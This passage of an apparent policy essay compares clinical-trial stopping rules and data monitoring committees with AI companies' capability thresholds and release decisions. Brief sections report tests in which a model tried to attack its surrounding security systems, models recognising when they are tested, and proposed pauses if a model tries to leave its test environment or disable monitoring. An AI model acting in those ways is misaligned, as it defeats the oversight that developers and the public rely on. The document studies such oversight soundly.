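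Nobody needs an exact value for H to have that conversation. At a probability of 5%, the two expected losses are equal when H is 19 times D, so the chair can ask each member whether wrongly releasing this model would be more than 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. That question is still hard, but most people could answer it and give some reasons.

A dispute about facts needs a different remedy. Suppose the evaluator and the security specialist both think H is nine times D, but the evaluator puts the probability of danger at 5% and the specialist puts it at 20%. They should read the transcripts together, or ask for a test on which they would predict different results. Members can also vote the same way while disagreeing about both the facts and the stakes. Someone with an estimate of 2% and a threshold of 1% will vote to withhold, and so will someone with an estimate of 20% and a threshold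 of 10%.

The calculation also helps with compromises, such as a month's delay for more tests, which does much less harm than a permanent refusal. If the evaluator puts the harm from a delay at a tenth of D, her threshold for delaying is 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%. At a probability of 5%, she should prefer the delay to an immediate release, provided the tests are good enough to reveal the danger.

### Where the threshold breaks down

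The most common difficulty will be that nobody knows the probability. Jeffrey notes that many statisticians of his time thought there was often no reasonable way to assign one, which doesn't mean that all the possibilities are equally likely. A range can be enough to decide a vote. If the evaluator can say only that the probability lies between 2% and 20%, the ethicist will vote to withhold, because the whole range is above her 1% threshold. The evaluator can't decide, because her 10% threshold falls inside the range, so she has more reason to want further tests than the ethicist does.

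When even a range is guesswork, some people turn to minimax, the statistician Abraham Wald's rule. In its simplest form, the rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of releasing a model is H and the worst result of withholding it is D, so a body following it that thinks H is larger would never release anything. Jeffrey considers minimax far too pessimistic as a general rule. He concedes that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but says we lack an account of when.

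Some people reject the trade-off altogether. A lawyer or ethicist may hold that a company has no right to expose hospital patients to a risk of death, without their consent, in order to sell software. This member can't give a ratio of H to D, because no benefit to customers would change the answer. Setting H to infinity would lower the threshold to zero, and the body would have to block every model with any chance of being dangerous. The body would do better to treat the right as a separate condition that any release must meet, and to weigh harms and benefits only among the options that meet it. The members would still have to argue about how small a risk must be before it no longer violates anyone's right.

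H and D are also totals, so they don't show who bears the losses. Two releases could have the same H and D, and therefore the same threshold, but put different people at risk. In one, the people at risk are the customers, who also get the benefits, while in the other they are patients of small clinics that will never use the model. Many people would find the second release much harder to defend. Members could count harm to bystanders double, but they would then have to justify doubling it. The clinic manager probably has a view on this that the calculation leaves out.

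The formula is useful for finding out what members disagree about, but much less reliable for making their decision.

### A technical phase and a political phase

Collins and Evans defend a more careful separation of facts from values than the simple division of labour. They divide a public decision about technology into a technical phase, which produces knowledge about the world, and a political phase, which deals with preferences and priorities. Collins and colleagues stress that these phases are aspects of a decision and need not happen in sequence. People qualify for the technical phase through relevant expertise or experience, so a scientist can send a substitute only if the substitute is equally expert. Anyone affected by the outcome can take part in the political phase, by voting or through a representative. Scientists can take part in it too, but only as citizens or stakeholders.

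Collins and Evans acknowledge that politics influences science, and they cite a historian's finding that scientists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh saw features in the brain that matched their positions in local politics. But they argue that this does not mean the scientists should have consulted Edinburgh's politicians about the structure of the brain. Courts are never free of bias either, and nobody concludes that judges should be more biased. For the same reason, Collins and colleagues can agree with Douglas that science is never entirely free of values and still tell scientists to go on trying to keep values out.

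The separation fits the threshold fairly well. Collins imagines that gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines. This would not make strong waves any more likely to exist, but it would give politicians a reason to take an unlikely possibility more seriously, so in the formula H would rise and p would stay the same.

Collins and colleagues say that in a democracy, the political phase takes priority. Politicians may reject expert advice, but they must not misrepresent it. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, declined to distribute anti-retroviral drugs for HIV and claimed that scientists disagreed about them, although there was a strong consensus that the drugs worked. He thereby presented a political choice as a scientific one and avoided responsibility for it.

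Campaigners can also present a moral objection as a technical one. When the owners of the Brent Spar oil installation wanted to sink it at sea, a campaign forced them to dispose of it on land. Everyone in the technical debate eventually agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological damage. Collins and colleagues think some of the opposition was moral and came from a belief that people should keep the sea pure. To somebody with that belief, calculating the benefits of sinking the installation would be like doing a cost-benefit analysis of torture. Collins and colleagues regard keeping the sea pure as a legitimate political aim, as long as nobody presents it as a finding about pollution. An ethicist who would oppose a release at any level of risk should likewise tell the other members so, and not dispute the evaluator's numbers.

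### Who chose the question?

Jasanoff (2003), *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, and Wynne (2003), *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, soon criticized Collins and Evans. Brian Wynne, the sociologist who studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, mainly objects that experts have often made a political choice before the technical phase begins, by deciding what the question is.

Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, gives the example of calling a dispute over a new technology a "risk issue". Anyone who does so assumes that the public worries only about risk. People who reject the experts' estimate may understand it and be worried about something else, such as having to depend on an institution they don't trust, but someone who assumes they worry only about risk will naturally conclude that they haven't understood it. If the evaluator tells the clinic manager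 that the probability of danger is only 5%, the manager might object that the company never asked the clinics whether they wanted to live with such a model at all, and no estimate of p would address that objection.

In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff asks whether it is enough to assess a technology's consequences or whether we must also evaluate its aims. She wants people to see the political foundations of technical policy more clearly. She would have experts and citizens examine how a problem is framed, who is vulnerable, how harms and benefits are distributed, and what a society can learn from its failures.

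Wynne gave a more concrete example in an interview with Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), *Strife of Brian*. The European Food Safety Authority assesses genetically modified crops by comparing them with ordinary intensive farming. A crop can seem no more harmful than what farmers already grow, but the same crop might look needlessly damaging when compared with ecological farming. The choice of comparison can decide the result, yet it is presented to the public as part of the science. An AI company makes a similar choice if it argues that its model is no more dangerous than models already on sale. The new model would pass that test even if the existing ones were too dangerous.

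Wynne also described research from the 1970s and 1980s on why countries with the same studies of a pesticide reached different decisions about it. Their committees had often assumed different standard scenarios for how people would be exposed.

Collins and colleagues answer by dividing the problem in two. They call deciding which question matters political framing and accept, quoting Wynne, that this belongs "in principle" to "every democratic citizen". The second part, technical formulation, is deciding which kinds of expertise the question requires, and they leave it to technical experts, with help from social scientists who understand how experts work. In Cumbria, officials treated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes in soil and plants. They should have treated it as one of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, which would have shown them that they needed the farmers' expertise.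 Since nobody wanted the sheep to stay radioactive, Collins and colleagues regard this as a technical mistake.

This answer concedes Wynne's most important point, that setting the question is political. It is less convincing about what follows, because questions of the same kind keep coming up during the technical work. Wynne points out that the US National Research Council recognised this in 1983. When toxicologists know what a chemical does to rats but not to people, they need an assumption to get from one to the other, and if the evidence can't supply it, somebody has to make a policy choice. An evaluator has the same problem when estimating the likely number of attacks on real clinics from 6 successes in a test environment. Collins and colleagues themselves acknowledge that framing affects formulation, and that experts sometimes reconsider only after determined political pressure.

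In practice, Wynne's position is closer to that of Collins and Evans than it sounds. Wynne says that if he chaired a food-safety panel, he would point out the normative choices inside the science so that policy makers had to justify them in public. Collins and Evans also want politicians to take responsibility for their decisions. They and Wynne disagree mainly about how much of the science contains normative choices.

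### Separate findings and a shared question

The clearest procedure a mixed body can take from Collins and Evans is to write two findings, one on likelihood and one on acceptability. The evaluator and the security specialist would write the finding on likelihood, giving a range, their reasons and any disagreement between them. The other members could question it but not change it. All five would then write the finding on acceptability, and the engineers' views about fairness would count no more than the clinic manager's. If the body released the model despite a high estimate, or blocked it despite a low one, the estimate would stay in the record unchanged. Readers could then see which part of the verdict to challenge, even if the members had not voted on the two findings separately.

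The weakness of this procedure is that it can hide value judgments in the finding on likelihood. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, and a short log would provide much of that precision. For each choice that could have gone either way, the evaluator would record what she did, which error it made more likely, and how the result would change under the alternative. The entry for the crashed tools would give both 15% and 25%. The ethicist could then say which of the two errors worried her more, without pretending to know how the tool works.

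Jasanoff and Wynne would begin earlier, with a meeting where all the members decide together what question to ask. In a more recent essay, Jasanoff calls for "more inclusive processes for framing policy questions" and more attention to dissent. The members would decide which harms to consider, what to compare the model with, how many attempts a realistic attacker would make, and whose losses count. They could also write down in advance roughly how much worse they think a wrongful release would be than a wrongful refusal, for the same reason that a data monitoring committee (DMC) agrees its stopping boundaries before it sees the data.

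Such a meeting takes time and could easily drift into a general debate about AI, so it needs a deadline and a written result. The members should be able to reopen that result if the tests reveal a danger nobody had considered. Both procedures seem worth adopting, because reporting findings separately does little good if the tests addressed the wrong question, and choosing the question well doesn't stop an engineer from skewing an estimate. The meeting has to happen while the company is still planning its tests, because a body that first meets when the results arrive will have little choice but to answer the developer's question.

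## Setting the conditions for stopping in advance

People who see the results before deciding what would worry them can easily settle on a standard that the results happen to meet. A data monitoring committee (DMC) also has a statistical reason to set its standard early. It checks the accumulating data several times, and each check increases the risk that it will be misled by random variation.

### How repeated looks mislead

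If a trial compares a new drug with an old one that is equally good, the two groups' results will still differ a little by luck. Statisticians describe a difference by its P value, the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least that large. By convention, they call a result significant when P is below 0.05, so a committee that analyses the data once, at the end, has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

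If the committee analyses the data at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as P falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten analyses it is about 19%, and if the committee could keep analysing new data indefinitely, a false alarm would be certain. This happens because the difference between the groups fluctuates as results come in, and the committee stops when the difference is unusually large.

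With five separate trials, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be even higher, at 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance is lower for five looks at a single trial because their data overlap. The fifth look includes everything from the first four, so a committee that saw nothing odd last time will probably see nothing odd this time.

### Three stopping boundaries

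A stopping boundary deals with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at about 5%. Statisticians have several ways of sharing out that 5%. Stuart Pocock's boundary requires the same P value every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming made it almost impossible to stop at the first look and gradually easier after that. John Haybittle and Richard Peto suggested requiring P below 0.001 at every look before the end, which leaves the final analysis almost unchanged. For five looks, the committee would consider stopping at these P values:

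| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 (final) | 0.016 | 0.041 | about 0.05 |

The O'Brien-Fleming values come from requiring z to reach 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k of five, where z is the gap between the groups divided by the gap that chance typically produces. The thresholds are 4.56 at the first look, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04, slightly above the 1.96 that a single analysis would require.

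A hypothetical trial will run until 250 patients have died, and investigators analyze the results after every 50 deaths. At the third analysis, 60 patients have died on the new drug and 90 on the old one, in groups of equal size. If the drugs were equally good, each death would be equally likely in either group, and the typical gap due to luck would be √150, or about 12.2 deaths. The actual gap is 30 deaths, which is 2.45 times the typical gap (z = 2.45), so P is about 0.014.

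A committee using Pocock's boundary would now consider ending the trial, because the P value of 0.014 is below the threshold of 0.016. A committee using the O'Brien-Fleming boundary would continue, because its threshold at this look is 0.0084, and so would a committee using the Haybittle-Peto boundary, whose threshold is far below 0.014. The same P value at the fourth look would cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary too. All three boundaries keep false alarms to roughly 5%, so the trial's designers cannot choose between them on statistical grounds alone. Their choice depends on how much they fear stopping too soon, and they have to make it before they know which boundary would favour the drug.

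Pocock came to think that the boundary named after him lets trials stop too easily when a treatment appears to work. In *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit*, Pocock (2005) asks for proof beyond reasonable doubt, since the decision may change how doctors treat everybody else. His boundary and the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at its last interim look both typically allow a trial to stop at a P value of around 0.02, which he regards as usually too weak. He would either cut the overall chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% or use the Haybittle-Peto boundary, and even then he would not apply the boundary while only a few patients had died or fallen ill.

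### Looks at unplanned times

The table is for a committee that knows when it will meet. But patients may join more slowly than expected, or the committee may need an extra meeting after a worrying report from another trial. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with a method called alpha spending, where alpha is the permitted chance of a false alarm.

Under this method, the statisticians decide before the trial starts how much of the 5% the committee may have used by the time any given share of the data has arrived. The simplest rule is to use it in proportion to the data. If the committee unexpectedly meets with 30% of the data, it may use 30% of the 5%, or 1.5 percentage points, so it would consider stopping at a P value of 0.015. If it meets again at 50%, it may use one more point, and the statistician works out the new boundary after allowing for the overlap between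 the two looks. Many trials use a rule that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and makes only about 0.3 of a point available by the halfway mark.

So the committee can fix a rule in advance without fixing a timetable. But it can't let exciting new results prompt an extra meeting, because the timing would then depend on the data and the budget would no longer hold.

### Why harm needs less proof

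Committees often require less evidence of harm than of benefit to consider stopping a trial of a new drug. A trial might require P below 0.001 for benefit but only 0.01 for harm. If 100 patients had died, the committee would consider stopping for benefit if at least 67 of them had been on the old drug, and for harm if at least 63 had been on the new one.

The reason is that the two mistakes differ in how much harm they do, as with the release threshold that weighs a wrongful release against a wrongful refusal. If the committee wrongly concludes that the drug works, doctors may give a useless treatment to thousands of people for years. If it wrongly concludes that the drug is harmful, patients lose a drug that might have helped them but keep the treatment they already had. The argument is weaker when doctors already prescribe the drug widely, because they will want strong evidence before they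 give it up.

### When a committee departs from its boundary

A stopping boundary normally covers only one of the many outcomes the committee sees. Pocock calls it "only one useful objective component" of a harder decision, which also depends on side effects, other outcomes and the results of related trials. If people will take a drug for decades, a benefit in the first year may not justify stopping the trial, however small the P value.

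The ASCOT trial, for example, compared an older treatment for high blood pressure, based on the drug atenolol, with a newer one based on amlodipine in more than 19,000 patients. The investigators had chosen major coronary events, such as heart attacks, as the primary outcome. At one interim analysis, coronary events did not differ significantly between the groups, but patients on the newer treatment were having far fewer strokes (P < 0.001). After much debate, the committee let the trial continue. Some months later it stopped the trial early, although the difference in coronary events was still not significant.

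Pocock gives the reasons. Doctors already knew that the main benefit of blood pressure drugs is to prevent strokes, so the result was neither surprising nor in an obscure category. The difference was large, at 422 strokes on atenolol against 327 on amlodipine. By then significantly more patients on atenolol had also died, and it no longer seemed fair to keep people on the older drugs for the sake of the comparison.

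These are good reasons, but a committee that may stop for any outcome it finds alarming loses the protection of its 5% limit, because with enough outcomes, one will look alarming by chance. It would have been better to include strokes in the stopping boundary from the start. Pocock accepts the decision in ASCOT because the evidence was so strong, but thinks most trials that stopped early for benefit should have continued.

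The committee for CHARM, a set of trials in 7,599 patients with heart failure, instead voted to continue after the results crossed its stopping boundary of 0.001. It did so at the fourth interim analysis, when 339 patients had died on placebo and 260 on the drug candesartan. By the planned end, the reduction in deaths had shrunk from 24% to 9%, with a P value of 0.055, so stopping early would have exaggerated the benefit. Continuing past a boundary doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm, but it may harm the patients on placebo if the drug really is saving lives.

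### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The closest equivalent at AI companies is the capability threshold, a description of something a model could do that would call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set out such thresholds. OpenAI's is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of its approach.

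| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | "Critical" hacking ability: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | The model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
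| What follows | The company maintains or improves its current protections and analyses the remaining risk in a public report | The company halts further development until it has specified good enough safeguards | The company prepares a safety case and reviews the remaining risk before outside release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" |

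None of these thresholds is a number, and an evaluator would need to do a good deal of interpretation to apply them. For example, the evaluator would have to decide whether a model that breaks into two well-protected systems can break into "many". The companies' thresholds also cover different dangers. None of the four in Anthropic's policy is specifically about hacking, so the model that completed 6 of 40 hacking tasks might raise questions under OpenAI's thresholds that it would not raise under Anthropic's.

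OpenAI sets numerical "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group then considers the scores together with other evidence, such as how good the tests were. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the real threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. This is fairly close to how a DMC uses a stopping boundary, except that the members of OpenAI's group work for the company.

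Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which should warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold as part of its response. A trial committee that moved its boundary after the data had crossed it would no longer control its rate of false alarms. Google DeepMind's practice is easier to defend, because an alert should come early and closer study may show that it came too early. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an adjustment is sound or just convenient, particularly when they don't know who makes it. A commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its new governance section "thin".

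Most of the trial charters that Eckstein and colleagues compared gave numbers without principles. The AI frameworks explain at length what the company fears, but give few numbers that would commit it to anything.

### How the thresholds have changed

Anthropic has revised its policy most often, and keeps a public log of what it changed and why. The first version, from 2023, relied on tests that the company specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or indicate danger too soon, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

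Anthropic (2026) also admitted several lapses under the first version. One round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin. The new version doubled the interval between rounds from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic's reasons are plausible, since rushed tests are often poor, but it relaxed two requirements that it had just failed to meet.

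A rewrite in February 2026 went further by separating what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations alone, because a careful developer that paused would leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If its argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve.

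The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, concluded in its assessment of the rewrite, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. That is reasonable, since a commitment nobody expects to hold under pressure was never worth much, but the rewrite also leaves outsiders with less to hold Anthropic to.

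The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its latest model did not cross the existing threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. The rewrite introduced a new definition, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July. The timing doesn't show that the company was avoiding its own rule, but trials set their boundaries in advance partly to prevent that suspicion.

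OpenAI also used to say it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk", but it relaxed this rule in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no practical part in its work. Its current framework also lets it reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

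Although some changes have loosened the rules, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels in April 2026 for capabilities that could do significant but less than severe harm. Companies have generally been more willing to say how they will change their policies than when they will stop development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 12 company policies included an update procedure but only eight included conditions for halting development.

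### The first model to cross a critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule in August 2026. On August 7, the company decided, based on strong early test results, that a model called Astra might have reached Critical hacking ability. It concluded on September 1 that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Security experts then gave it a well-protected web browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. A fixed score on the public test would have been a poor guide here, which supports Anthropic's complaint about tests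 chosen in advance.

Under the framework, OpenAI will halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its actual response was closer to a slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, which also followed the breach at Hugging Face, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after deciding that Astra might be Critical.

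Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on when it had "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was the judge of that. The 2025 framework also said that the company expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. As of August 18, OpenAI had planned the update but not made it.

The threshold probably still made a difference. OpenAI treated the model as dangerous once it could no longer rule the danger out, delayed work it wanted to do, and told the public. Without a written threshold, it would have been under less pressure to do any of this. But with a DMC's boundary, outsiders would have known what result counted as crossing it. Here they had to trust the company's account of both the crossing and the remedy.

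### Where the comparison with trials fails

A DMC compares two groups made similar by random assignment. A body reviewing an AI model usually has only the model, with no matching comparison group. It can compare Astra with its predecessor, but the two differ in many ways. Some thresholds refer to a comparison that is difficult to make. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, but fewer and fewer people work with only those tools. Evaluators can sometimes run an experiment in which one group of volunteers gets the model and another gets only a search engine. This is the closest equivalent to a trial, and a body should request it where it is safe and affordable.

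Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The company looks for a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself has plausibly caused. Knowing what AI caused would require knowing how fast progress would have been without it, and there is no control group for comparison. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it merely offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

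In a trial, the last patient gets the same drug as the first, so the committee can combine the results. But a developer changes its model between tests, through further training, new safeguards or better tools. Results from March may not predict how the model behaves in June. The boundaries in the table don't apply here because they assume growing data about one unchanging treatment.

Repeated looks can still mislead the body, and more dangerously, by making an unsafe model appear safe. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release but has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. After each failure, the developer adjusts a safeguard and tests again with fresh tasks, then applies for release as soon as the model passes. If the adjustments achieve nothing, the model's chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The error grows faster than it does in a trial, where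 successive looks share data. To keep the chance over five attempts below 10%, the test would have to be strict enough that a dangerous model had only about a 2% chance of passing each time.

A trial also gives patients roughly the treatment they would receive afterwards. But an AI test may include questions the model has seen before, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and attackers may try harder than the testers did. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas a DMC seldom has to treat a drug trial that way.

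### Rare but extreme harms

The greatest difference concerns harms that are very unlikely on any one occasion. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An expert body needs the chance of such a harm to be tiny, and tests are bad at showing that it is.

Suppose evaluators run a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results, statisticians set this probability at 5%:

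(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 clean tests. If people use the model ten million times a day, that could mean 100,000 failures a day. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million clean tests. If one test failed, they would need about 4.7 million tests in all.

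The rule applies to some of the evidence for Astra. In tests based on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is clearly an improvement, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of tests. If Astra made no attempts in 30 tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 10%, compared with about 0.1% after 3,000 tests.

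Even three million tests would be enough only if they resembled real use, and attackers don't choose their requests at random. They look for a wording that gets past the safeguards and then reuse it repeatedly. For deliberate misuse, having skilled people spend a few weeks trying to break the safeguards may therefore be more useful than running a million automated tests, although if they fail, no formula can convert that result into a probability.

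A drug trial with 3,000 patients can also miss a side effect that kills one patient in 5,000, which is why regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. Such a drug harms patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but a single successful attack on a power grid may do most of its damage before anyone can withdraw the AI model involved.

### What a charter for an AI body could specify

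The formulas for stopping boundaries mostly don't carry over to AI, but a mixed body can still follow the same practice of writing down what it will do about each kind of result before anyone knows the result. The lawyer and the ethicist can participate fully, because the work is mainly deciding which mistakes to guard against.

Anthropic's objection that fixed tests go out of date is serious, and alpha spending suggests an answer. Lan and DeMets could not predict when committees would meet, so they set a rule that works whenever a committee meets. A charter could likewise leave the choice of tests open but specify who may replace a test and on what grounds, and require them to do so before the model under review has taken it. The old and new tests could run side by side once, so everyone can see whether the new one is easier to pass.

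The charter should also say who has the burden of proof. In a trial, the committee lets the study continue unless there is strong evidence against it. For a release, it seems wiser to make the developer show that the model is below the limit. If the limit on the hacking test is 30%, the body could require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below it. A model that completes 6 of 40 tasks would just pass, since its interval ends at 29%, but one that completes 7 would fail, at 32%. This rule gives the developer a reason to run more tasks. A model that completes 30 of 200 has the same 15% success rate as one that completes 6 of 40, but its interval ends at about 21%.

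Since a single task can decide the result, the charter has to specify in advance how many attempts the model gets, what counts as success, and what happens when a tool crashes. It should also limit retests. A developer might get one retest after a failure, with new tasks and a written account of what it has changed. The body should see every result, including the failures.

Some events should trigger a pause whatever the score. If a model tries to leave its test environment or disable the software that monitors it, the body could require the developer to stop testing until someone finds out why. One such event may be harmless, just as a few extra deaths on a new drug may be due to chance. But a week's pause does much less harm than a breach, so the body can act on weak evidence, as a DMC does when a drug may be causing harm.

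No body can arrange millions of realistic tests before a release, so the charter should cover what happens afterwards. The developer could first offer the model to a limited number of users and report confirmed attacks within a day, and the body could state in advance how many would lead it to recommend restricting access. Real use provides far more trials than testing can, but it reveals only the failures that somebody notices, and those failures can harm people. For the worst dangers, therefore, the body has to be satisfied with the safeguards before release. Its approval should also lapse when the developer gives the model new tools, because the earlier tests didn't cover what the model can do with them.

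Finally, the members should be able to depart from their own rules, as the committees for ASCOT and CHARM did, since no charter will foresee everything. They should have to record the rule, what they did instead and why. It is sensible to make limits easier to tighten than to relax. The members could tighten a limit at once if a new danger appeared, but any relaxation would apply only from the next model, not to the one under review. A developer whose model had narrowly failed to meet the limit would find this frustrating, and would sometimes be right that the limit was too strict. It would still have to wait, or persuade the body to make an exception and defend it in writing.

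## What evidence the members see and how it is presented

Even after members agree on a limit, they depend on other people for the figures they compare with it. A data monitoring committee (DMC), for example, rarely sees a clinical trial's raw records. Hospitals send the records to a central database, a statistician compares the treatment groups, and the members read a report before they meet. By then, other people have decided what to analyse, what to leave out and how to present the rest.

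### Who analyses the data

Traditionally, the statistician who helped design the trial also analysed the interim data. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA acknowledged that this arrangement is appealing because the statistician knows the trial extremely well and can answer the members' questions. It becomes a problem when the trial's leaders want to change something partway through.

Ellenberg imagines a trial of a drug for heart failure. Another trial then reports that a related drug does little for heart failure but clearly prolongs life, so the first trial's leaders consider making survival their main outcome. If their statistician has seen the interim results, she already knows whether the change would make the drug look better, so she can't advise them impartially. Even if she keeps quiet, her manner may give the results away.

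Most industry trials therefore use a second, independent statistician, who analyses the interim data and presents them to the DMC but has no part in running the trial. By 2024, the FDA described this as the usual practice. But the second statistician may know less about the trial and explain it less well. Ellenberg mentions the alternative of letting the original statistician report to the DMC and bringing in another only if the trial's leaders want to change the design. The FDA conceded in 2006 that the traditional arrangement had mostly worked well, and that an outside statistician paid by the sponsor may feel some of the same pressure as an employee.

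There is little evidence on how much harm the traditional arrangement does. *Developing guidance for a risk-proportionate approach to blinding statisticians within clinical trials* (Iflaifel, Sprange and colleagues, 2023) compared 83 British trials whose statisticians knew the treatment groups before the final analysis with 69 whose statisticians did not. The odds of a statistically significant result were almost identical (odds ratio 1.02), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 2.13, so the true odds could be anywhere from about half to about twice as high when the statistician knows the groups.

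Parker (2023), in *The unblinding of statisticians in clinical trials*, objects that such a wide interval can neither establish bias nor rule it out. Averaging could also hide a serious bias in a few trials. Parker thinks the main danger is a statistician who watches the results and also advises on how to run the trial, since investigators usually turn to that person about changing the design. This seems right, and it suggests that separating the two jobs is most useful where plans are likely to change.

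### What goes into the report

Like the meeting, the report is usually split into an open part that the sponsor may read and a closed part that compares the treatment groups. In *The RIO trial*, a study of HIV treatment, the closed part also covers whether the groups were similar at the start, who withdrew and which other drugs the patients were taking.

The open part can easily reveal too much. Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, asked members of two professional societies what a DMC may share. Of those who answered, 64% would share the combined event rate, such as the proportion of all patients who have died, but 63% would keep the control group's rate secret. Suppose 80 of 700 patients have died, including 15 of the 250 on placebo. Anyone who knows both figures can work out that 65 of the 450 patients on the new drug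 have died, or 14.4% against 6% on placebo. Borg Debono and colleagues advise against sharing even the combined rate, because people may guess the control group's rate from earlier studies. Only 12% of the people they invited responded, so the survey is a weak guide to opinion in the field.

The problem with the closed part is its length. A report on a few hundred patients can easily exceed 1,000 pages, according to Vandemeulebroecke, Baillie and colleagues (2023), in *DMC reports in the 21st century*, and each member may have only a few paid hours to read it. Vandemeulebroecke and colleagues partly blame sponsors who want to "cover all bases", and report writers who have never served on a DMC. Writers often follow the order of the database, so a member who notices an abnormal blood test may have to search a separate document to learn what else happened to that patient. *Data Monitoring Committee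 Reports* similarly describes reports that overwhelm members with detail but still give them too little information.

Vandemeulebroecke and colleagues would start from the questions members ask: whether one group is suffering more harm, whether the groups already differed at the start, whether several measurements indicate the same problem, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Their report would open with a short description of the trial and the DMC's previous recommendations and concerns, followed by simple graphs and then one-page histories of the patients who had serious problems. The plan is sensible, but they base it on experience and did not test whether it improves decisions. Three of the four worked for the drug company Novartis.

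Members can't weigh benefit against harm if they receive only data on harm. Committees are often given only this data, according to DCRI's *Data Monitoring Committees Need Complete Data to Protect Patients*. If a drug causes ten serious bleeds and prevents 40 deaths, a committee that sees only the bleeds might stop a trial that ought to continue. In its 2024 draft, the FDA also asks for both kinds of data.

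### Whether members should know which group is which

Some people would not tell the DMC which group received the new treatment. The members would compare groups labeled only A and B, which might make them more objective and would limit the damage if somebody lost a report.

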